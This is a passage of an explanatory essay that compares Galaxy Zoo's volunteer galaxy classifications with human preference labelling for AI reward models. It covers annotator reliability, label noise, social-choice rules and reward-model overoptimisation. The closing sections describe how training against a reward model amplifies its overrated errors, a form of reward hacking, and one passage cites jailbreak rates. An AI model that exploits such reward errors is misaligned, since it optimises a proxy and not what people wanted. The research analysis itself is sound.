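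Experts also differ from one another. In the second catalogue, EFIGI, 11 astronomers found bars in 42 per cent of their galaxies, compared with 18 per cent in Nair's catalogue. The two samples contain different galaxies, but the figures also depend heavily on what counts as a bar. If we leave out the bars that EFIGI's astronomers rated as barely visible, their figure falls to 17 per cent.

Experts do not always follow their own definitions, either. Astronomers traditionally sort spirals into subtypes by the size of the bulge and how tightly the arms are wound. But when Willett and colleagues tried to reproduce Nair's subtypes from the volunteers' votes, the best-fitting formula used only the votes about the bulge, and adding the votes about the arms made no real difference. This fits earlier findings that experts pay little attention to the arms when they assign a subtype.

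The result for rings seems much better. Walmsley and colleagues report in *Galaxy Zoo Evo* that volunteers using a phone app confirmed 3,735 of the 3,840 rings in an expert catalogue. The paper gives this as 97.6 per cent, although the counts work out at 97.3. The test included only galaxies with rings, so it could not measure how often volunteers see rings that are not there. Ronald Buta, the astronomer who made the catalogue, had also chosen his galaxies from those in which Galaxy Zoo 2 volunteers had noticed a ring, which makes later volunteers' agreement less surprising.

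In Galaxy Zoo 2, volunteers could report a ring only after answering "yes" to "Is there anything odd?". Nair's catalogue contains 308 ringed galaxies for which no volunteer voted "ring", and 84 per cent of these had an inner ring, between the bulge and the disk. A volunteer who didn't know that rings were of interest had little reason to call such a galaxy odd.

Jiménez, Alfaro and colleagues (2023), in *CzSL*, assume that expert labels are more accurate than those of volunteers, whose abilities vary widely and are unknown. They train a network on volunteers' labels and then adjust it using experts' labels. Trusting experts more makes sense where the answer depends on knowing what to look for, as with inner rings. But the assumption can fail for individual galaxies, as with the bars that Nair apparently missed.

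Agreement with professionals therefore shows that volunteers can usually read an image as a trained person would. Both groups could still be wrong about the galaxy, because they look at the same kind of picture and may miss the same faint arms.

### Sharper images and simulated galaxies

A better telescope can show what both groups missed. Walmsley and colleagues found that when volunteers reclassified Galaxy Zoo 2 galaxies from deeper images, a larger share voted for "featured" and for finer details. Among galaxies that most volunteers called featured both times, the typical vote fraction rose from 0.84 to 0.90 for spiral arms and from 0.21 to 0.24 for bars.

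Part of the earlier disagreement therefore came from missing evidence rather than differences between people. The new votes are also readings of an image, and a deeper one might change them again. The team had also changed how it processed the images and which colours it combined, so depth may not explain the whole rise.

Developers could run a similar test on AI feedback. They could ask people to compare two responses, then give a new group the same pair along with search results, the code's output or a specialist's notes. If the votes move strongly towards one response, the first group lacked evidence. If the votes stay evenly split, the disagreement is more likely to be about taste or values.

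Simulations offer a stricter check, because researchers know what they put into the image. This is especially useful for bars, since estimates of the share of nearby spirals with a bar range from 25 to 70 per cent. In *The detectability of bars at high redshift*, Gonçalves, Machado and colleagues (2026) took 141 barred galaxies from TNG50, a computer simulation of how galaxies form. They calculated how the galaxies would appear in Euclid telescope images from about 5 billion light-years away, adding dust, blur and noise, then ran Zoobot, the network trained on Galaxy Zoo votes, on the results.

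Zoobot found 31 of the 141 bars, or 22 per cent. A method that measures how far a galaxy's light departs from circular symmetry found 79, and fitting ellipses to the light found 66. (The abstract gives 80 and 67.) Together, the three methods found 107 of the bars and missed 34. Blurring in the images must have caused some of Zoobot's misses, but not all, since the other methods found many of those bars in the same images.

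In one borderline case, Zoobot detected a galaxy's bar in Euclid's sharpest image but missed it in a colour picture that combined that image with a blurrier infrared one.

These results are weaker evidence about the volunteers than they may seem, because Gonçalves and colleagues showed them no images and Zoobot may perform poorly on simulated galaxies. The researchers also counted a bar as found only if Zoobot predicted that at least half of volunteers would report one. For most of Nair's weak bars, fewer than half of the actual volunteers reported a bar. The study's main test included only barred galaxies, so it did not measure false alarms.

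Even in a simulation, someone has to define a bar. In the catalogue the researchers used, a galaxy counts as barred if its mass departs from circular symmetry by more than 0.2 on the usual scale. The most successful method applied the same threshold to the galaxy's light, which gave it an advantage over the other two.

### Why so little training was enough

Galaxy Zoo taught its volunteers very little before they began. The original project required more than 11 correct answers out of 15 on a quiz. Galaxy Zoo 2 showed volunteers small drawings next to the possible answers but never told them whether they were right. GZ CANDELS had an optional help section with example images.

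This was enough because the evidence was in the picture. Anyone with normal eyesight can see whether a smooth blob has arms, and the questions required little more than that. Volunteers did worse when they needed to know in advance what to look for. In Galaxy Zoo 2, the drawing of a bar showed it crossing the whole disk, which may explain why volunteers overlooked shorter ones. They reported many more after the team added an answer for weak bars.

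Experts can also draw on knowledge that is not in the image. Walmsley and colleagues mention a network trained on experts' labels that was more confident than the volunteers about whether certain small galaxies had spiral structure. They suggest that the experts' labels did more than describe the images. An astronomer who knows that a galaxy belongs to a type that normally has arms may report arms that she can barely see.

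For objects that are hard to recognise, astronomers give volunteers more training or use experts instead. In Space Warps, the Zooniverse project for which SWAP was written, volunteers looked for galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs. The organisers mixed simulated arcs in with the real images and told volunteers immediately whether they had found them. *Galaxy Zoo Evo* uses labels from ten experts per image for the same task in Euclid images.

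### Which AI judgements have an answer

For AI feedback, it is therefore useful to ask where the evidence is. An annotator may be able to find it in the response or look it up, or she may need years of training to learn it. For some questions, the only evidence is her own opinion.

| Kind of judgement | Example | Where the evidence is | What 40 untrained people's votes measure |
|---|---|---|---|
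| Checkable | Does the code pass its tests? | In the result of running it | How convincing the code looks |
| Expert | Is this dose safe for a patient with kidney disease? | In medical knowledge | What people without that knowledge believe |
| Taste | Which of two correct explanations is more pleasant to read? | In the reader | How many people prefer each one |
| Contested values | Should the AI help to write a harsh political satire? | In each person's values | How many people hold each view |

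A single response can raise all four kinds of question, so it makes sense to ask them separately. For example, a doctor could check the dose in a medical answer while other people judge whether the explanation is clear.

Votes are a poor way to settle questions that can be checked directly. Running code, for example, takes less work and is more reliable than asking 40 people whether it works. Questions about simple visible features, such as whether a response cites a source, are closest to what Galaxy Zoo asks, and the method should work about as well for them as it does for galaxies.

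Votes are in one respect better evidence about matters of taste than about galaxies. Astronomers worry that everyone might be wrong about the real object. If 30 of 40 people prefer the shorter explanation, that worry mostly disappears, because the developer wanted to measure people's preferences. But it matters much more who the 40 people are. A spiral galaxy looks much the same to a student in Lagos and a pensioner in Oslo, so Galaxy Zoo can accept any volunteer. The student and the pensioner may want quite different things from an AI system, and a sample of one group won't reveal the other's preferences.

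### Mistakes that annotators cannot see

The comparison with Galaxy Zoo is weakest for questions that need expert knowledge. Volunteers can see when a galaxy image is blurry, and their votes usually split. But a false statement in a well-written answer may look exactly like a true one, so people can agree on the wrong verdict with no sign of doubt.

In Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's study, annotators overlooked errors in assertive responses. Annotators also miss failures that require no special knowledge to notice. Ghafouri and colleagues report that when a model in the PRISM dataset simply repeated the user's prompt, the same annotator scored the response 1 out of 100 on one occasion and 47 on another.

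Extra votes help only if each person is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose that annotators vote independently on which of two medical answers is correct:

| Chance that each person is right | Chance that the majority of 5 is right | Chance that the majority of 41 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 10% |

If a persuasive error lowers each person's accuracy to 40 per cent, asking 41 people instead of 5 makes a wrong majority more likely. The votes alone do not show whether this has happened, because a 24 to 17 majority looks the same whether the 24 are right or wrong.

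Developers could borrow Space Warps' solution by taking responses that specialists have approved, inserting an error such as a wrong dose or a made-up reference, and mixing the altered responses with ordinary ones. The share of planted errors that annotators catch would show which questions they can judge, and immediate feedback might also teach them what to look for. But a planted error may be easier to spot than one that a language model makes on its own.

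### Preferences that change from day to day

A question of taste has a right answer only if people have stable tastes. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that RLHF often takes this stability for granted. They point to decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, and gave nearly unrelated answers when researchers asked again months later. People also form opinions on the spot. Some choose A over B and then rate B higher.

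To look for this in AI feedback, the researchers searched PRISM for cases where one person had rated nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, or 20 per cent, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of these the prompt, response and model were identical, and the researchers sorted them by likely cause:

| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
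| No real opinion | 25 | A reply to "Hello" that one person rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| An opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| A mistake in doing the task | 4 | The reply that repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| A real opinion, not yet settled | 1 | Agreement that an insurrection's leader can't be a good person, rated 63 and 85 |

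The "no real opinion" cases make up 57 per cent of the table, but the researchers included only cases where the ratings were already known to be inconsistent, so the figure does not apply to preferences in general. They decided between the first two causes largely by subject. They counted a changing rating of a greeting as no opinion, and a changing rating of a controversial reply as an opinion formed on the spot. Their finding that the cause depends on the subject therefore follows partly from how they sorted the cases.

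An unstable preference can still be useful. Someone who chooses A on three days out of four has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry model can represent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many opinions formed on the spot, and agree that people probably have stable views when one response is clearly better. They object to treating every inconsistent answer as a weak preference, including answers from people with no preference and answers that depend on irrelevant wording. They leave open whether removing such answers would produce better reward models.

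Unstable answers matter less to astronomers. A volunteer might call the same blurry galaxy smooth today and featured tomorrow, but the image doesn't change, and when the team accidentally uploaded galaxies twice, the combined votes of two different crowds were almost the same. If a developer collected votes on AI replies, similar agreement between crowds wouldn't by itself show that people had a preference. If 40 people with no preference between two replies to "Hello" choose at random, their vote will be close to even, and so will the vote of 40 others who do the same.

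A simple precaution is to let people say they have no preference. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, survey results change dramatically when "I don't know" is an option. Galaxy Zoo has offered similar answers, such as "can't tell" for the number of spiral arms.

### Are 39 per cent of the labels wrong?

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public collection of comparisons for training a helpful and harmless assistant. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 39 per cent of its labels are noisy. The researchers used Cleanlab, a program that compares each label with a model's predictions and flags those that look wrong. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples.

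A flag means that the model gave the label a low probability, which can happen without any mistake. If people split 75 to 25 on every pair of responses, even a perfect model's predictions would differ from a quarter of their honest labels. Pan and colleagues say only that the flagged samples "potentially contain noisy preferences".

How they counted the samples may also have raised the figure. HH-RLHF's training set has about 161,000 comparisons, and 321,600 is twice that number. The paper is about models that judge one response at a time, so the researchers probably split each comparison into a "good" response and a "bad" one. But losing a comparison only means that the other response was better. If both are excellent, the loser is still labeled "bad", and the program is likely to flag it.

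The results for other datasets fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged 1 to 6 per cent of the labels in three datasets that score each response separately. It flagged 48 per cent in SHP, which, like HH-RLHF, records which of two responses people favoured. If 48 per cent of SHP's labels really were wrong, the dataset would be barely more accurate than one labelled at random.

Some of HH-RLHF's labels are surely mistakes. Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers disagreed about 37 per cent of the time when they judged the same kind of data. That is close to the 39 per cent estimate but does not confirm it, because when two people disagree, either might be right.

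Pan and colleagues describe preference data as subjective, yet in their mathematics they assume that every response has one true value and treat any other label as an error. Their experiments do not test this assumption. They used the three datasets with separate scores, deliberately flipped some labels, and measured how well their method recovered the original ones. This shows the method can cope with artificial errors. But it leaves out labels that conflict with those of similar responses, so it could easily discard an honest minority opinion.

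To find out how many labels are wrong, someone would have to investigate a random sample of flagged and unflagged comparisons. Checking facts would expose some errors, and asking the original annotators again would expose carelessness. Reasonable people would probably still disagree about many of the comparisons.

### Asking for a rule or for an opinion

Developers can avoid some of this confusion by deciding, before they collect any labels, whether annotators should apply one set view or give their own. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) calls guidelines for the first approach prescriptive and guidelines for the second descriptive.

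For example, a developer could define an insult in detail, with examples, and ask annotators whether a response contains one. If two annotators disagree, either the definition is unclear or one of them has misapplied it. The developer could instead ask, "Would this response offend you?" Both annotators may then be right, and their disagreement is a valid result. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment on hate speech, annotators with detailed guidelines agreed with one another far more than those who gave their own opinions.

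Galaxy Zoo is mostly prescriptive. Its guide explains what a weak bar looks like, and nobody asks volunteers for their own idea of one. Sparrow's 23 rules worked the same way. HH-RLHF is closer to descriptive, because Anthropic largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a consistency test can't detect this, since each person may apply their own meaning every time.

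The choice also determines which parts of Galaxy Zoo's method make sense. Giving less weight to an annotator who often disagrees with the others is reasonable under prescriptive guidelines, because she is probably misapplying the rule. Under descriptive guidelines, it discounts the opinions the developer asked for. If a dataset's instructions don't specify which kind of answer annotators should give, later users can't tell an error from an opinion.

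Prescriptive guidelines do not make a contested question factual. If a developer's rule says that an AI should refuse to write harsh political satire, annotators may agree almost perfectly about which responses break it. Their agreement shows that the rule is clear, but whether the rule is good is still a question of values, which the developer has decided instead of the annotators.

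## Combining people who want different things

When 40 volunteers vote on whether a galaxy has a bar, astronomers treat the votes as evidence about the galaxy. Volunteers in the minority were probably mistaken, and they lose nothing when the catalogue records the majority's answer. But if people vote on how an assistant should talk about religion, those in the minority may not be mistaken, and they will have to use an assistant that talks in a way they dislike.

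The galaxy vote is a problem of estimation, which means working out a fact from many imperfect reports. The vote about religion is instead one of collective choice, because it has to pick a single outcome for people with different aims. With enough good votes, an astronomer can get as close to the answer as the image allows, but a developer could know exactly what every person wants and still not know what the assistant should do. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, 2024) point out that the standard way of fitting a reward model is a form of estimation, because it treats people's choices as noisy readings of a common truth.

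### Three causes of a 60 to 40 split

Suppose 24 of 40 annotators prefer response A to response B. The pair may be hard to judge, so that any annotator would choose A about six times in ten. Many annotators may be careless. If one in five sees that A is better and the rest click at random, A gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 per cent of the votes. Or the annotators may want different things, with 24 who always prefer answers like A and 16 who always prefer answers like B.

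| Cause | Chance that a person gives the same answer twice | Votes on a pair with an obvious winner | Who votes together on similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pair | 52% | Nearly unanimous | Nobody in particular |
| Careless crowd | 60% | About 60 to 40 again | The attentive fifth |
| Two groups | 100% | Nearly unanimous | The same people every time |

The vote fraction is 0.60 in all three cases, and a large set of anonymous single labels would also look the same. To tell the cases apart, a developer needs to know who cast each vote. The same people also have to judge many of the same pairs, and some of them should judge a pair again after they have forgotten it.

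Hosseini and colleagues can estimate trust without repeated labels, but only because their method assumes that one reward is right for everyone. This assumption rules out the possibility that two groups legitimately want different things.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and notes that these causes interact. For example, people from different backgrounds may read an ambiguous sentence differently, so the same pair can be both hard to judge and divisive.

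### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues also examined why people disagree. They set aside pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Annotators still chose different winners on 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, often several for one pair:

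| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preferences, not from annotators' mistakes. However, they inferred the causes from the text and did not ask the annotators. They could have attributed a split vote to a difference in length when some annotators had barely read the pair. Three of the researchers labelled the same pairs and agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

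Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for differences in values in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose one of four responses to each. The researchers had selected two of the responses to represent opposing values and a third to represent a balance between them. The opposing values included traditional and religious values versus secular ones, and security versus self-expression.

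People in every country spread widely along both scales. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their average scores were nearly all secular and self-expressive, in a region that contained only 41 per cent of the people. People's values probably vary less than their scores do, because each person answered only about seven prompts on each scale and chance alone would scatter their averages. People's scores had a single peak near the middle, so they do not suggest two separate camps.

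The narrow range of the models' answers also affects preference data. In 60 to 80 per cent of cases, a set of four responses from a model contained no traditional answer, or none that put security first. Annotators cannot choose a response they aren't shown, just as volunteers could not report a weak bar until the Galaxy Zoo team added that answer. Asking one model to write four responses with diverse values raised the share of sets containing a traditional answer from 15 to 60 per cent.

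The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. It records who made each comparison, and at least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 of the prompts. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's older dataset, has one annotator per prompt and does not identify the annotators.

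### When the majority's favourite loses

Knowing which annotators disagree does not settle how to combine their preferences. Suppose all annotators are careful and consistent, but 55 per cent rank three responses in the order A, B, C and the other 45 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, so A is the majority's favourite. But if each pair appears equally often in the data, a Bradley–Terry model puts B first, with best-fitting scores of 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C.

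| Comparison | People who prefer the first response | What the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 37% |
| A or C | 55% | 73% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

Training raises a response's score if it wins more often in the data than the model predicts, and lowers the score if it wins less often. The scores stop changing when each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. With 100 votes on each pair, A wins 55 + 55 = 110 comparisons, B wins 45 + 100 = 145, and C wins 45 + 0 = 45. A response needs a higher score to have more predicted wins, so B gets the highest score, followed by A and then C.

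The totals are also the result of the Borda count, a voting rule from eighteenth-century France in which each voter gives an option one point for every rival ranked below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the match is general. With unlimited data, equally sampled pairs and a score that can take any value for each response, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by Borda count. (Their proof adds a small penalty on large scores, so that a best fit always exists.)

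B is a reasonable choice here, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 45 per cent of people rank A last. But the developer never decided to prefer compromises to majority favourites. The winner also depends on how often C appears in the comparisons, even though nobody ranks C first. If the pairs that include C appeared less than about two-ninths as often as the pair of A and B, the same people's votes would make A the winner.

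Annotators could exploit this. If 36 of the 55 people in every hundred who support A falsely ranked C above B, B's total would fall from 145 to 109, and A would win with 110. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators may have a reason to misreport their preferences.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The annotator's identity is one example. In their main illustration, a company trains an assistant to help students apply to American colleges. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students to pay. Suppose that students would rate two answers out of ten as follows:

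| Answer | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Share who prefer it | Average rating | Lower of the two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 8 | 9 | 20% | 8.2 | 8 |
| Leaves it out | 9 | 2 | 80% | 7.6 | 2 |

The answer that mentions the grant has the higher average rating, but a comparison records only which answer a student prefers, so the reward model learns to leave the grant out. Collecting more comparisons would not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average ratings from comparisons alone.

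They also show that if hidden context only adds independent random noise of the same kind to the rating of every response, the Bradley–Terry model does rank responses by their average rating. Ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting this condition, but the grant does not, because it matters far more to one group than to the other.

### Testing reward models as voting rules

Social choice theorists judge voting rules by axioms, properties that a good rule should have. Ge and colleagues tested reward learning against two of them. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred one scores higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices on all the pairs form one ranking, the scores follow it. In the example above, the majority ranking is A, B, C, and the Bradley–Terry model breaks the second axiom by putting B first.

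The Borda count satisfies the first axiom because it never reverses a unanimous preference. But a real reward model calculates scores from features of the responses, so each score can't be set independently. Ge and colleagues prove that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, fitting it with the Bradley–Terry loss, or almost any similar loss, can violate both axioms.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the cause with a single annotator and three responses. Suppose that she values a response at 0.1 × detail + accuracy:

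| Response | Detail | Accuracy | Her value | Score from the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.100 | about 1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 | about −0.01 |

If the total size of the model's weights is limited, the model fits best by putting nearly all the weight on detail, because X differs so much from the others. Z then scores below Y, even though the only annotator prefers Z. With several annotators, disagreement limits the weights without an explicit limit, because large weights produce confident predictions, which fit poorly when people disagree.

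A more flexible model does not remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, of two responses, the one everyone prefers can still get the lower score when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a neural network with limits on its size and weights. Changing the data helps more. If the differences between compared responses point equally in all directions and have equal length, a weighted sum respects unanimous preferences under some further assumptions, though it can still violate majority consistency. These proofs show what can happen, but not how often it happens in practice.

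In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) designed a training method that directly penalises violations of unanimous and majority preferences. They tested it on a real dataset that identifies each annotator, and the resulting reward model had 16 per cent fewer violations than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model of the same kind. They also found an incorrect value in Ge and colleagues' proof, but report that correcting it leaves the theorem intact.

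### Preferences that form a circle

Majority preferences can form a circle even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

No set of scores can reproduce these votes. In a Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds preference corresponds to a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the score would have to rise by 0.69 at each of the three steps round the circle and still end where it started. The best-fitting model gives all three responses the same score, which makes an orderly three-way conflict look like indifference.

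In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study how this depends on how detailed a reward model's representation is, meaning the list of numbers that summarises a response. They split the model's avoidable error into error from treating different responses as the same and error from preferences that no single score can fit. As the representation becomes more detailed, the first kind shrinks while the second tends to grow. If the representation cannot distinguish A from C, for example, the circle of preferences is hidden, but the model loses real information.

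The researchers found this pattern in simulated data and in people's preferences about jokes and sushi. The total error was often lowest at a medium level of detail, presumably because of how the models were fitted. This should not lead developers to prefer a crude representation, because extra detail can always be ignored, so a more detailed model's best possible fit is never worse. The more useful finding is that better reward models will not remove this kind of disagreement.

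### Ways of choosing for a divided group

A developer could still keep **one pooled reward**. Most of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are about things like length and format, where a compromise does people little harm. An assistant trained on a pooled reward needs no information about its user and gives everyone the same answer. Pooling also tends to discount extreme ratings, which harms the low-income students but stops a small group with extreme views from dominating.

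Someone who puts the low-income students first could **protect the worst-off group** by choosing the answer whose lowest group rating is highest. In the grant example, this means mentioning the grant, because the lowest rating is 8 with the mention and 2 without it. The argument for this rule is strongest when one group has much more at stake than the others. But the rule needs ratings that can be compared between groups, which pairwise choices do not provide, and it could let any group with strong enough dislikes veto an answer.

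Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a related idea on the HH-RLHF dataset, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgment scored the harmful response higher for 25.1 per cent of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into responding harmfully. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each response, and ranked responses by a score near the bottom of the range. This lowered the rate to 13.4 per cent, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. However, the experiment involved two sets of instructions rather than two groups of people with different interests.

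**Separate reward models** avoid the conflict when people do not have to share an answer. In the example with three responses, the larger group could get A and the smaller group B, so everyone would get their first choice. On HH-RLHF, a model trained only on helpfulness judged helpfulness correctly 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 68.2 per cent for the pooled model. Zhang, Milli and colleagues trained language models towards each end of their two value scales. Models trained on deliberately varied responses won about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons, while those trained on ordinary sets of responses did little better than the originals, even when the responses came from 21 different models. GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and judged the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn different values but does not show that real users were happier.

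There is little evidence from real users. According to *Diverging Preferences*, earlier work on personal reward models and on new training objectives for divided groups relied on simulated disagreement. A personal reward model also needs enough data about one person, and that person's preferences must be stable. It may reward flattery, or answers that harm other people.

**An explicit voting rule** lets people see the choice and argue about it. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe one called Ranked Pairs. When majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it breaks the circle by dropping the preference with the smallest margin. If that is A over B, the result is B, C, A. Ge and colleagues designed a rule for reward models whose scores are weighted sums of a response's features. It fills the ranking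 from the top. For each place, it considers only the responses that the features and the unanimous preferences allow there, and picks the one that beats the most rivals by majority vote. This rule satisfies both of their axioms.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, any rule that always produces a consistent ranking must either overrule some unanimous preferences, let one voter decide everything, or let the order of two options depend on how people rank a third. The Borda count has the third fault, which is why C could affect the order of A and B. But a developer who picks a rule openly at least knows which of these faults it has.

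People who disagree about particular answers may still agree on **written principles**, such as presenting both sides of a religious dispute. Anyone can read these principles and object to them before training begins. Developers must still combine the principles when they conflict. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter and prove that a response can get a higher reward than one that is more helpful and less toxic. Their remedy, choosing the comparisons evenly, is more practical here because there are few principles and the developer controls which responses to compare. It does not settle who should write the principles or how much each should count.

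These approaches suit different disagreements. A personal model makes sense for answer length, since users can decide that for themselves. But the user shouldn't be the only one to decide whether the assistant helps with something that could hurt other people, and a public rule is easier to defend in those cases.

### Publishing the votes

Because Galaxy Zoo publishes its vote fractions, astronomers can choose their own cut-offs. If a preference dataset kept every vote, later developers could likewise apply a different voting rule, or correct for a shortage of low-income annotators, without collecting new judgements.

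Vote fractions alone don't show whether the same people are outvoted repeatedly. If votes on two pairs of responses each split 60 to 40, the same 40 per cent may have lost both times, or different people may have lost each time. Telling these cases apart requires a dataset that links each person's votes, as Community Alignment does with codes in place of names. The distinction hardly matters for classifying galaxies, because nobody is worse off for being outvoted twice.

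A catalogue can also leave a galaxy's 60 to 40 vote unresolved, but an assistant has to give its user an answer. If 60 per cent of users prefer answer A and 40 per cent prefer B, always giving A would please 60 per cent but disappoint the same people every time. Matching the vote, by giving A to a random 60 per cent of users and B to the rest, would please only 52 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

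An assistant can come closest to publishing the split by explaining both views or asking the user what they want. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges, which developers often use to compare models, can penalise such responses. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner for 74 per cent of the pairs that divided people, about as often as for the pairs on which they agreed. The researchers also looked at the prompts in a public benchmark that their model predicted would be the most divisive. In six cases, one assistant asked what the user meant by an ambiguous prompt, and in five of them the judge preferred the other assistant's response.

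## Using the trained model as a target

A Galaxy Zoo network's predictions don't affect the galaxies, so if it wrongly predicts a bar for 2 per cent of unbarred galaxies, the error rate stays at 2 per cent. But developers train a language model to raise the scores it gets from a reward model. If the reward model overrates 2 per cent of responses, training makes responses of that kind more common, because it rewards mistakenly high scores as much as accurate ones.

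### The best of 100 responses

Part of the problem appears before any training. Suppose a developer generates 100 responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling. Each score is the response's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is about 3.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for how much of this is real:

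expected true quality = score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Here the two variances are equal, so the winner's expected quality is half its score, or about 1.8. If the developer could choose by true quality, it would be 2.5.

| Responses to choose from | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
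| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

If better labels halved the typical error to 0.5, the expected quality of the best of 100 would rise to 2.2. Under these assumptions, selecting harder widens the gap between score and quality but never lowers the expected quality.

That changes if the largest errors are on rare, bad responses. In a small mathematical example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), average true quality rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 as selection becomes stricter, then falls towards 0.10 as selection increasingly favours one bad output with a very high score. If the largest error is on a common output instead, stricter selection lowers quality from the start.

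### Weird and Wonderful

Astronomers face this problem when they search for rare objects by picking extreme scores. *Through the Citizen Scientists' Eyes* (Mantha, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) describes a search called Galaxy Zoo: Weird & Wonderful. The team trained a network to reproduce 250,000 images from the Subaru Telescope, then scored 1.5 million images by how badly the network reproduced them, since it should do worst on unusual ones. About 2,000 volunteers looked at some 15,000 images from the worst-reproduced 1 per cent, mixed with about 185,000 others chosen at random, and clicked on any galaxies that interested them.

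The overall score had no appreciable correlation with the volunteers' choices. In one group of similar images, scores were high but volunteers had clicked on very few. Astronomers inspected random samples from this group and found that more than 95 per cent of the images were faulty, with coloured streaks, large patches of noise or overexposed areas. The score had worked as designed by rating these images as unusual, but the astronomers wanted unusual galaxies.

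The 95 per cent figure applies only to that group, which stood out because volunteers had passed over it. The network had learned from images alone, so the case is evidence about choosing by extreme scores, not about networks trained on votes. The harm was limited because the survey contained a fixed number of faulty images, and people could look at them and move on. But if a developer had used the same score to train an image generator, the generator would probably have learned to produce streaks.

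### What training adds to selection

Best-of-n sampling can only pick a response that the language model might have written anyway. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so it may write responses that the original model would almost never have produced and that no annotator has judged. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers are better throughout the labelled data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length well past the point where it is useful.

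A Galaxy Zoo network also has to work on unfamiliar items, such as the many Euclid galaxies that are fainter or smaller than any the volunteers saw. But the difference between these galaxies and the training data doesn't grow, and the team could reduce it by asking volunteers to classify a sample of the faint ones. In reinforcement learning, continued training moves the responses further and further from those the reward model was trained on, especially towards responses that the reward model overrates.

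### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao and colleagues measured the combined effect at OpenAI in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and checked the results with the gold model.

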